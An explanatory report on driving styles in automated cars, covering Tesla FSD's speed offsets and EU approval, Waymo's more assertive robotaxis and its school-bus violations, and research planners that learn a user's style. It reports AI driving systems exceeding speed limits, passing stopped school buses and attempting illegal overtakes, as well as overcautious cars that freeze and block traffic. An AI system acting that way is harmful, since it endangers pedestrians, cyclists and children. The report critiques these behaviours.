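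Tesla's argument about misread limits deserves a better answer than a ban. If the car reads 50 km/h on a road where the limit is 80, it travels 30 km/h too slowly. A 50% offset largely solves the problem by raising the ceiling to 75, but it also allows 75 km/h on the next street, where the limit really is 50. The driver could instead correct the limit for that stretch of road, or press the accelerator, and the correction could expire at the next sign. That would fix the misreading without letting the car speed routinely.

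The argument about traffic is harder to resolve, because accepting it would mean letting a car break the law when other drivers do. A car surrounded by speeding drivers may be safer at that moment if it goes slightly faster. But every car that speeds makes speeding more normal, and the limit protects pedestrians on that street only if most drivers keep to it. A regulator that wants traffic to move at 60 km/h can raise the limit instead of allowing cars to exceed it.

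### Speeding in Belgian 30 km/h zones

In November 2026, several news sites reported that FSD had repeatedly broken speed limits and tried to pass cyclists illegally in Belgium. The reports drew on tests by Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) had already described these tests in September. The group drove about 400 km over three days in July, after Belgium had recognised the Dutch approval. Neither this article nor the later coverage gives the software version, so it is hard to tell whether Tesla has since fixed the problems.

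*Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that FSD exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones, at an average of 44 km/h. In 90% of the zones it displayed the wrong limit, often 50 km/h, even when the screen had just shown that the car recognised the 30 km/h sign. It did not display the correct limit on any of six cycle streets, where Belgian law gives cyclists priority and forbids drivers to overtake them. The supervising driver had to stop several overtaking attempts.

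A speed of 44 km/h is dangerous in such a street. If a car doing 30 km/h responds to a child after one second and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in just under 13 m. At 44 km/h it covers about 12 m before it begins to brake, and it would still be doing about 43 km/h when it hit a child at that distance.

The headline about a homicidal maniac is unfair, however, because Johanna.be also found that FSD was cautious around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them without being forced to. The group has a cause to promote, and its three-day test around Brussels was too small to show how often FSD misreads speed limits in Europe. But a small test is enough to reveal an obvious fault, such as a car recognising a sign and then displaying a different number.

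Removing the offset, as Sweden demands, would not have prevented most of this speeding. If a car's system registers a 30 km/h limit as 50, the car can drive at 44 km/h with no offset. With a 50% offset, the same error would allow it to drive at up to 75 km/h.

Making the driver responsible for correcting the car does not fully solve the problem either, because the display also showed the wrong limit in these zones. Johanna.be compared the display to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50. An attentive driver would still see the roadside sign, but anyone who missed it would have no reason to slow down.

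A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD, replied that FSD was "a learning system" and that the driver "remains 100% responsible". RDW said it would consider the report in its monitoring. The Flemish ministry's own evidence was fairly thin. It relied mainly on the Dutch tests and added 5,000 km of driving in a single car, according to newmobility.news' *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (2026). None of Tesla's six test cities is in Belgium.

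### The EU vote

For EU-wide approval, Tesla needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. They vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, which discussed FSD on 30 June and 6 October. Loupia (2026) reported in *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* that the October agenda allowed only 25 minutes for it and did not include a vote.

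Political support grew in the autumn. Germany's transport minister backed rapid approval in October, and Tesla offered to rename the system, according to Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*. It is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counted 12 supporting countries after Italy's endorsement in November. That count may not predict the vote well, because a country can allow FSD on its own roads and still hesitate to approve it across the EU. Estonia, for instance, had not decided how to vote when it allowed FSD.

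The committee's next meeting moved from 1 to 7 December and then to the 15th. Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, reports that the draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, also describes a vote at that meeting as possible. Until then, FSD remains legal in the Netherlands and in the countries that have recognised the Dutch approval. If the member states reject it, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, and the other countries' recognitions end at the same time.

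The decision will also affect other carmakers. If the member states approve FSD, Article 40 of the same regulation requires the European Commission to take steps to adapt the rules, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. Traficom expects that to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could offer the newly permitted functions. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that a vote on one product is therefore a decision about a whole class of systems, made in private and without formal input from safety groups. This wider effect is a strong reason to treat the speed functions separately, because evidence that FSD changes lanes safely doesn't help decide whether every carmaker should be able to offer a 50% speed offset.

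The committee could require changes to FSD instead of accepting or rejecting it as it stands. A Traficom specialist said before the June meeting that further changes to the approval were possible and might affect the system's features. Removing the offset, or limiting it to a few km/h, would meet Sweden's main demand without changing the rest of the system. The Belgian results suggest that Tesla should also first have to show, zone by zone, that the car displays the limit on the sign.

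### Five styles in China

Chinese drivers have yet another set of styles. A video caption of 4 December 2026 on 新浪网 lists five: 树懒 (sloth), 轻松 (relaxed), 标准 (standard), 迅捷 (swift) and 疾驰 (roughly, galloping). It adds that drivers can fine-tune the maximum speed with the scroll wheel. Although the fastest style has a tamer name than Mad Max, it may not drive more tamely, as profile names are an unreliable guide to speed even in the United States.

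| Market | Manner of driving | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, version 14 | Five profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max | Depends partly on the profile |
| Europe | No profiles | Offset of up to 50% above the detected limit |
| China, December 2026 | Five styles | Maximum speed adjustable with the scroll wheel |

If the caption is accurate, a Chinese driver can combine quick lane changes with a modest top speed, a combination unavailable to American and European drivers. For this to make the car safer, the maximum speed would have to hold in every driving style, and the driver should not be able to set it above the legal limit.

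The Chinese and European menus also weaken Tesla's case for its American one. Elluswamy called maximum-speed control an "anti pattern" in August 2026, yet Tesla lets drivers in Europe, and apparently in China, adjust the maximum speed. The control may still have the drawbacks he had in mind.

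## Waymo: a driving style set by the operator

Waymo, a robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, sets the driving style of its cars itself, whereas Tesla leaves part of that choice to the driver. Waymo's cars drive at Level 4 in several American cities, including San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Riders cannot shorten the following distance if they are in a hurry or lengthen it if they are nervous.

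### What a rider can change

Riders can control the trip and the cabin, but none of the controls described here changes how the car accelerates, follows or changes lanes. Waymo's *In-car features* explains how to set the temperature, legroom and audio, contact support, or make the car pull over at the next safe spot. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* says riders can change the destination or cancel the trip, and PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber* describes adding stops from a console between the front seats. Waymo tells riders not to touch the steering wheel, pedals or gear shifter, and the ride stops if they do, according to PYMNTS.

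Riders can influence the driving style indirectly. Waymo (2021) wrote that riders report whether a drive felt smooth, and that its team reviews this feedback to improve the service. A complaint about hard braking may therefore change later software for everyone, but it will not change how the car drives that rider home the same evening. The feedback also covers only how the driving seems from inside the car.

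Riders have no driving controls, so they cannot make the hasty takeovers that Ma and Zhang saw in their simulator. But a rider who dislikes the style can only put up with it or get out.

### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

Waymos used to be known for driving timidly. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars that let everyone else go first at stop signs. One rider, Jennifer Jeffries, sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it.

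In June 2025, David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that engineers had been testing more human-like behaviour. SFist (2025) quotes his reason: "Being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable". He thinks other drivers can better anticipate a car that behaves as they expect a human to. He also said the changes had made the cars safer, though SFist had not seen the data.

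Chris Ludwick, another Waymo product director, told Bindley that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane beside a double yellow line. The law forbids both crossing the line and obstructing traffic. A human would drive around the truck, and Waymos now do too. This is reasonable if the car can detect that the oncoming lane is clear. Otherwise, it risks a collision with oncoming traffic to avoid delaying the drivers behind it.

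Witnesses also described behaviour that a blocked lane would not excuse. Two Waymos zigzagged between lanes in a tunnel, and another changed lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn but could not cite it, because California law did not yet allow citations for cars without drivers. A San Francisco resident said a friend had described a rolling stop, although Waymo says its cars are designed to stop completely. Ludwick would not discuss individual incidents, so it is unclear which of these manoeuvres, if any, resulted from the change in style.

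### The school-bus violations

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta passed a school bus that had its stop arm extended. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before. Austin's school district later documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing.

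Waymo explained the fault to regulators in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

1. The software already had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do.
3. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
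4. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Staying stopped for the bus should have been a safety constraint, but before it was corrected, the software gave higher priority to avoiding an obstruction.

Waymo installed the correction between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. Waymo therefore declined a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service around schools.

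The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo without passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

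In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymos, into whether the correction was adequate. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, but it has kept the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

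The correction may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA's first investigation continued for almost a year after the correction. If the rate had fallen by three quarters, nine months of school would still have produced slightly more incidents than those two months. Waymo had described the problem as solved, but the later incidents show that it was not.

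### Whether assertiveness caused the violations

No source shows that the change in style caused the school-bus violations. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* makes the connection most directly. It suggests that Waymo's cars picked up dangerous human habits as they became more assertive, but it relies on experts' concerns rather than technical evidence. One of those experts, George Mason University robotics professor Missy Cummings, instead suspects end-to-end learning, in which a single model turns sensor data into driving decisions based on patterns in human driving. Waymo says it combines this approach with separate modules. Futurism's *Straight Bussin* mentions the violations and the more aggressive programming together but doesn't claim that one led to the other.

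Waymo's recall report does not mention assertiveness. A connection is plausible, because in both the fault it describes and the new driving style, the car moves to avoid holding up others. But the features for priority vehicles predated the August release, and Waymo blames the new prediction method for making them misfire.

Waymo's explanation may also be incomplete. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that many of the cars in the videos never visibly stopped or slowed down, so they cannot have stopped and then moved off to clear the way. He too speculates about end-to-end learning. The January incident had a different cause, the assistant's wrong answer. Waymo could test whether driving style contributed by replaying the recorded encounters in simulation, with and without the assertive behaviour.

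### The crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026. The numbers below are calculated from its published counts and percentages.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| With any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
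| With an injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With an injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front-to-rear, with any injury | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The reduction in serious crashes is too large to be chance, but because there were only three such crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The comparison adjusts for where in each city the cars drive, but not for the time of day, and the human figures exclude motorways. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury than human drivers, and 90% fewer than recent cars with driver assistance, according to Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans*.

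These figures pool every software version, so they do not isolate the effect of assertive driving on safety. Waymo reported a 91% reduction in serious crashes when Bindley wrote about the new style in December 2025, and the figure has since risen to 95%. If assertive driving had made serious crashes much more common, the reduction would probably have shrunk, but with so few crashes, a modest increase could go undetected.

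A crash record also leaves out dangerous driving that does not cause a crash. None of the violations in Austin led to a collision, so they do not affect Waymo's figures in the table. Koopman therefore proposes a stricter standard that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, not just on average.

By Koopman's rough estimate, Waymo falls well short of that standard around school buses. He divides 24 violations by the roughly 200 Waymos in Austin to get a rate of 12%, compared with about 1% for human drivers. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that humans committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations there, but there are also far more human drivers. Koopman's comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi covers more miles in a day than a private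 car. If it drove five times as far, the equivalent rate would be 2.4%, still more than twice the human one.

### Risk to people outside the car

A passenger who chooses a faster or closer style gets a quicker trip, but shares the added risk with people who don't benefit. Unlike the passenger, a pedestrian has no seat belt or airbag. Jeffries now finds Waymos agile enough to take downtown, though she sometimes thinks "that was really close" as they pass another car. The people in that car share the risk of the close pass.

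Small differences in speed can matter greatly to people outside the car. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The Verge reports that the car had braked from 17 to 6 mph just before the impact. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, here 17² − 6² = 253, which is the square of 15.9. If the car had started braking at the same point and equally hard from just under 16 mph, it would have stopped before the place where it hit the child. No passenger had chosen the extra 1 mph, but a speed setting would let passengers change the car's speed by that much on every street.

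Leaving the decision to the operator does not give pedestrians a say either. Waymo presumably earns more from each car when trips are quicker, so it has its own reason to prefer a brisk style. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating around its schools but had no power to require it, and Waymo refused. Koopman wrote of the refusal that "it is not their gamble to make". Cummings pointed out that the district was asking for a pause of only about 45 minutes each morning and afternoon.

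Regulators do have that power, and they can use it more easily on one company than on thousands of passengers with different settings. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from its motorways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that Waymo then suspended driving on interstates nationwide and issued another recall, partly over junctions where police direct traffic. A single operator can also correct its whole fleet at once, as Waymo did within two weeks in November 2025, but one bad release puts the same fault in every car.

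### What overcautious driving costs other people

Waymo replies that timid cars also cause problems for people who did not choose them. A robotaxi that waits behind a delivery truck holds up everyone behind it, and some of those drivers will pull out to get past. If it brakes for an obstacle that other drivers would not stop for, the driver behind may react too late. Almost a year after Margines announced the more human behaviour, readers quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) still complained of cars that froze or overreacted to minor obstacles and caused traffic jams. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

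The crash figures are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. Front-to-rear collisions account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. We would expect this if Waymo had eliminated most other crashes but could not stop people from rear-ending its cars, though hesitant braking may also contribute. Waymo's summary counts crashes regardless of fault and does not separate those in which its car was in front, so we can't tell from it how much a more assertive style would help.

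Waymo's argument is strongest where hesitation blocks the road or surprises the driver behind, but it does not justify smaller margins around pedestrians. Marc Schreiber told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front, while he was still on the crossing. Waiting another two seconds would barely have delayed traffic. An operator can make its cars set off promptly at a green light but still wait until a pedestrian is well clear.

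People outside the cars differ on how they want Waymos to drive. Schreiber preferred them when they followed the rules strictly. Cossette Drossler, who makes rolling stops herself, does not want to be stuck behind a Waymo that comes to a full stop on an empty street, but she does not entirely trust one to judge when a rolling stop is safe. These are two individuals' reactions, and both knew or suspected that Waymo had changed its software. A fair test would have pedestrians, cyclists and drivers encounter the same car in both styles without telling them which was which, and would record their opinions and how much room they left the car.

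## Drive My Way and other systems that learn a user's style

Waymo gives every rider the same driving style, and Tesla offers a short menu of styles. Researchers are developing planners that learn a style for each user. A planner is the software that picks a car's next movement. It may learn from how the person drives, from which of two possible drives they choose, or from what they tell the car. Each method can pick up preferences about safety margins as well as comfort, so the designer has to decide how far a learned preference may change those margins.

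### Learning from demonstrations

When a planner has a weighted objective, engineers usually set the weights by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers them from a person's driving, by searching for a reward that would explain how the person drives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is a score given in advance, and the system searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible.

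Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard applied this to driving styles in 2015, so that users could simply show the car how they wanted it to drive. The method works roughly like this:

1. The system records a person driving and measures features such as speed, acceleration, jerk and distance to other cars.
2. It guesses a set of weights and plans a drive through the same situations.
3. It compares the two drives. If the planned one brakes harder than the person did, it raises the penalty on hard braking.
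4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the features of the two drives match as closely as possible.

The planner can then use the weights on roads the person has never driven, which a simple replay cannot do.

The method copies how a person drives, which may differ from how they want to be driven. Suppose someone follows the car ahead at 1.2 seconds but would like an automated car to keep 1.8. The search ends when the planner also keeps 1.2 seconds, and no one asks the user about the difference. In the replay experiment with 15 students, most of the evidence pointed to this kind of difference. Basu's dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, which grew out of that experiment, therefore develops ways to learn a style without demonstrations.

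### Learning from choices

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two simulated trajectories for the same situation and asked which they preferred. Choosing a trajectory is easier than demonstrating one, and it works for people who do not know what they want until they see it.

The reward R of a trajectory is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight. The probability that a user prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

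P(A) = exp(β·R_A) / (exp(β·R_A) + exp(β·R_B)),

where β describes how consistently the person chooses the trajectory with the higher reward. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 0.5 and β is 1.6, it is 69%. At a β of 5.65, it is 94%.

The weights are unknown, so the system infers them from the user's choices by applying the formula in reverse. Suppose a user is equally likely to mainly value long gaps or quick trips, and either kind of user would pick their favoured trajectory 69% of the time. If the user picks the longer gap once, the probability that they mainly value long gaps rises from 50% to 69%. After three such choices, it is 92%. The system also selects the next pair of trajectories so that the user's answer should rule out as many sets of weights as possible.

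A choice between two drives contains less information than a whole demonstration, so Basu and colleagues also asked people which feature, such as speed or distance to other cars, most influenced their choice. The two values of β above come from their pilot study, where β was 1.6 when people only chose a drive and 5.65 when they also named the feature. Naming the feature may have made people think more carefully, but the software also gave them easier pairs, which differed in only a few features.

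Ten students then answered 20 questions of each type. In ten new situations, they preferred the trajectory learned from the richer questions 74% of the time. The experiment compared two types of question, so it does not show that choices work better than demonstrations.

Safety was part of the driving style the software learned. Distance to other cars was one of seven weighted features, and the software enforced no minimum distance independent of the weights. The researchers removed rewards that encouraged crashes before generating the trajectories. This was a sensible precaution, but it excluded only the worst weights. They measured preferences but did not measure collisions or test the software with anyone riding in a car.

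### A slider for aggressiveness

*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to learn which of two actions is more aggressive, rather than which one a user prefers. It gives each action a style value from −1 (conservative) to 1 (aggressive). The user sets the value with a slider, and the car drives in that style.

A scoring rule, rather than human judges, compared the pairs of actions. It counted higher speed and more throttle as more aggressive. When another vehicle was within 20 m, it also counted a shorter distance to that vehicle and a larger deviation from the lane as more aggressive. The slider therefore changes safety margins by design, and a user who only wants quicker acceleration may also get a shorter gap to nearby vehicles.

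The software learned to drive from people who deliberately used different styles in a simulator. In 20 random scenarios, it safely completed an average of 92% of the distance, compared with 79% for a version with three separate styles. Liu and colleagues do not report this result for each slider position, so it is unknown whether collisions increase at the aggressive end.

They also report that STAGE reproduced human styles more accurately than its rival. That test is partly circular, because they used the same module to assign style values to the human drives and to score STAGE's imitation of them. They acknowledge that one slider position can feel different between situations. It might mean full acceleration from a standstill but a slow turn at a junction, so the user may have to keep adjusting it.

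### How Drive My Way learns habits

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a user's long-term habits with spoken or written requests such as "I'm tired" or "I'm late for work". The system is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and text into driving commands.

To collect examples of different habits, the researchers had 30 people drive 20 scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a steering wheel and pedals. The scenarios included overtaking, merging and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Each person also filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving.

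The long-term preference encoder turns this written profile into a list of numbers. A second encoder does the same for a short stretch of the person's driving, using the camera images, the car's movement, and the steering and pedal inputs. In training, the two encoders learn to give similar numbers to a profile and a stretch of driving from the same person, and different numbers to those from different people. The training formula has the same form as the one for pairwise choices, except that the software picks the matching profile from those of all the drivers in the training data.

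A new user therefore needs only a profile, which is convenient. But the car predicts the user's style from their answers and from how people with similar profiles drove, and two commuters of the same age and experience may want very different rides.

The researchers then trained the driving software to produce actions similar to each person's own. This part of Drive My Way has the same weakness as inverse reinforcement learning, because a person who drives briskly gets a brisk car even if they would rather have a gentler one.

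The tests also measured how closely the software's driving resembled each person's own. In one test, a program grouped the drivers by style and checked whether the software's drives fell into the right person's group. With 12 test routes per person, 92% of drives (11 of 12) did for two drivers from the training data, and 83% (10 of 12) did for two who were not in it. The comparison system, from *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025), lets users change the weights on speed and comfort during the drive. Between three and seven of its 12 drives fell into the right group.

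Ten evaluators also rated, from 1 to 10, how closely the software's driving resembled each person's. Drive My Way averaged between 7.8 and 8.7 for the same four drivers, and the comparison system between 3.5 and 6.2. The software evidently captures individual habits well, but Wang and colleagues did not ask the 30 drivers whether they would want to be driven that way.

### How an instruction changes the reward

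For short-term requests, the researchers trained the software with a weighted reward:

R = w_s·R_safety + w_e·R_efficiency + w_c·R_comfort.

The safety term is 1 if the time to collision is at or above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The efficiency term is highest at the preferred speed and falls as the car goes faster or slower. The comfort term is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within set limits.

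A language model, such as GPT-5, reads the instruction and a description of the scenario. It proposes the three weights, the time-to-collision threshold, the preferred speed and the comfort limits, all within upper bounds for each style. Experts review the proposals before training. The software then tries four actions in each situation and learns to favour those that score above the average of the four.

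An aggressive instruction raises the weight on efficiency and lowers the time to collision that counts as safe. As with the car behind the slow lorry, the change in weights alone can make a risky action the better one, and so can the lower threshold alone. Suppose the car can wait behind an obstacle or pull out into a tight gap, and the weights are fixed at 0.35 for safety, 0.35 for efficiency and 0.30 for comfort, as in one comparison version.

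| Action | Safety | Efficiency | Comfort | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Pull out, original threshold | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Pull out, lower threshold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Waiting gets a higher reward than pulling out until the threshold drops far enough for the tight gap to count as safe. After that, pulling out gets the higher reward, and an engineer who monitored only the safety term would see a perfect score even though the gap was as tight as before.

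The upper bounds and the expert review limit how far this can go, but they are not a safety constraint, because the reward only affects what the software learns. Wang and colleagues describe no separate check that rejects dangerous actions during the drive.

### Drive My Way's safety scores and ratings

The researchers tested the system on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated routes, and ended each run at the first collision. They do not report collision rates for each style. The closest available measure is the success rate, the share of routes the car completed properly, although a route can also fail for reasons other than a collision. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for violations.

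| Instruction | Success rate | Driving score | Average speed | Average distance to car ahead | Success rate with fixed weights | Distance with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 67.4% | 79.5 | 7.7 m/s | 26.4 m | 71.0% | 26.5 m |
| Neutral | 71.0% | 82.0 | 6.3 m/s | 27.6 m | 70.6% | 26.6 m |
| Conservative | 71.6% | 82.7 | 6.2 m/s | 30.1 m | 71.1% | 26.9 m |

The car failed 32.6% of the routes under aggressive instructions, compared with 28.4% under conservative ones. On Bench2Drive's standard set of 220 routes, that is a difference of about nine routes, so chance may account for some of it. Under aggressive instructions, the car followed the car ahead at a 12% shorter distance while driving 25% faster, so the time gap (average distance divided by average speed) was about 3.4 seconds instead of 4.9.

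Wang and colleagues conclude that the system adapts to instructions while maintaining safety. Even the aggressive version succeeded slightly more often than SimLingo, the model they started from, which completed about 66% of routes in every style. But asking for aggressive driving reduces the improvement.

The version with fixed weights helps to explain why. Its time-to-collision threshold still changed with the instruction, but its success rate and following distance hardly did. The researchers attribute the closer following under aggressive instructions largely to the threshold, but their figures suggest that the change in weights, probably together with the preferred speed, mattered more. An adjustable threshold could still be harmful, since it could have a larger effect when the weights also favour speed.

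An aggressive instruction can also do more harm when the driver's learned style is already fast. In emergency-braking scenarios, it lowered the driving score for the fastest of four drivers from 95 to 84, while the other three lost two points or less. On a road surface where the car may lose control, the car drove smoothly and stayed stable under a conservative instruction, but kept a higher speed under an aggressive one to get past the bad stretch quickly. A safety constraint on speed would have to override the aggressive instruction here, even if the user is late for work.

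Five evaluators watched videos of the different styles and gave each a single rating from 0 to 10 for how well the car followed the instruction, how smooth and efficient the drive was, and how safe it seemed. Averaged over all scenarios, Drive My Way scored 8.3 for both aggressive and conservative driving and 8.5 for neutral. SimLingo averaged about 7 for aggressive driving.

The individual ratings suggest that evaluators judged the drives partly by their own taste. In all four types of scenario, two evaluators scored the conservative drives highest, two preferred the aggressive drives and one preferred the neutral ones. The ratings are a poor measure of safety, since the aggressive drives scored as well as the conservative ones despite failing more often.

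### StyleDrive's adjustable measure of risk

A benchmark can also treat safety as a matter of taste. *StyleDrive* tests driving software on recorded scenes from the United States and Singapore, each labelled aggressive, normal or conservative. It keeps the scoring formula of NAVSIM, the simulator it is built on:

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC measures whether the car avoided causing a collision, and DAC measures whether it stayed in the drivable area. Both work like safety constraints, because causing a crash with another car or driving off the road makes the whole score zero, whatever the style. The terms in brackets measure progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C), and the benchmark adjusts all three to the style.

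A plan passes the time-to-collision test if no collision is predicted within 0.8 seconds for an aggressive style, 1.0 for a normal one or 1.2 for a conservative one. A plan with a time to collision of 0.9 seconds, a progress score of 0.9 and perfect comfort passes as an aggressive drive and scores 0.96, but fails the test as a normal drive and scores 0.54.

The aggressive threshold of 0.8 seconds can be too short for a car to stop. At 50 km/h, a car approaching a stationary obstacle covers 11 m in that time, but needs 12 m to stop even if it brakes instantly at 8 m/s². It could still swerve, and the collision term would penalize a plan that hits the obstacle. But the benchmark gives full marks for this margin, even though it leaves no room for a mistake.

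The progress term measures how closely the software matches a human driver's style by comparing how far each travels in four seconds. If the human covers 30 m, the software scores 0.70 whether it covers 27 m or 33 m. The term therefore penalizes driving slower than the human as much as driving faster, which is reasonable for testing imitation but not for testing safety.

Aggressive driving also scored worst on collision avoidance in the benchmark. When the researchers forced the best-performing software to use one style in every scene, it scored 97.4% in the aggressive style, 97.7% in the normal one and 98.2% in the conservative one. The shortfall from a perfect score was about 1.4 times as large for the aggressive style as for the conservative one. The tests were simulated, and the surrounding traffic followed its recorded paths without reacting to the car. The style labels describe how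 people drove in those scenes, so a good match does not show that a passenger would enjoy the ride.

### RESPOND's risk threshold

*RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a learned style only when the risk is low, which is meant to keep preference separate from safety. The software combines fixed rules, a memory of earlier situations and a language model. Once per second, it chooses an action such as accelerating, slowing down or changing lanes.

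The software measures risk by calculating an area of danger around each vehicle and scoring how much these areas overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk level is the higher of the scores for the vehicle ahead and the vehicle behind. The software follows the user's preferences when the risk level is below 0.75. At 0.75 or more, it ignores them and either uses actions that have worked before or lets the language model choose from a restricted set.

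The user teaches the system by correcting its proposals. If the car proposes to keep its current speed and the user would rather accelerate, the software stores a rule such as "if the risk ahead is below 0.6, accelerate". The system learned a "Sporty" style from about 20 decisions. At one decision per second, that is about 20 seconds of simulated driving, far less than a demonstration-based system would normally need.

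The threshold did not prevent collisions. On a simulated four-lane motorway, the standard version completed every 30-second run without a collision, while the Sporty version did so in 80% of runs. The Sporty version averaged 19.4 m/s, 15% faster than the standard version's 16.9 m/s. Most of the success rates in the paper are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 runs per setting. If so, the Sporty car crashed in four runs and the standard car in none, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ .11). PADriver, a rival system with three trained styles, shows a clearer trend, with success rates of 97% for its slow style, 83% for normal and 57% for fast.

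Chen and colleagues write that the threshold ensures that personalization does not compromise "collision-critical decisions". Its weakness is that it applies only to the current risk. A car may accelerate when the risk is 0.5 and, a second later, face a risk of 0.9 while going too fast for any available action to help. At 19.4 m/s, it travels more than 19 m between decisions. To prevent this, the software would have to predict the results of a preferred action before carrying it out, and reject the action if it might leave the car with no safe options.

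The threshold is also rather high. The system labels any risk of 0.66 or more "Danger", so a user's preference can still apply in some situations with that label. Lowering the threshold to 0.66 would fix this, but the measure would still cover only the present. It also leaves out cars alongside, which the software handles with separate lane-change rules.

The researchers tested the standard version on 53 dangerous lane changes from recorded German motorway traffic. Experts judged its proposed action safer than the human driver's in 45 cases and less safe in three. This is encouraging for the standard version, but no car carried out the proposals, and the researchers did not test the Sporty style.

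### What happens with people in the car

| System | Role of safety | Collisions in the aggressive style | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between trajectories | Weighted, after removing rewards that encourage crashes | Not measured | Ten people judged simulated drives |
| STAGE | Adjustable, since the slider also changes distances | Not reported by style | Simulation |
| Drive My Way | Weighted, with adjustable weights and threshold | Not reported, but more failed routes | Simulation, with people rating the drives |
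| *StyleDrive* | Fixed for collisions and road edges, adjustable for time to collision | Slightly worse collision-avoidance score | Simulation based on recorded traffic |
| RESPOND | Fixed threshold for ignoring the style | More, though possibly by chance | Simulation, with recorded traffic for the standard version |

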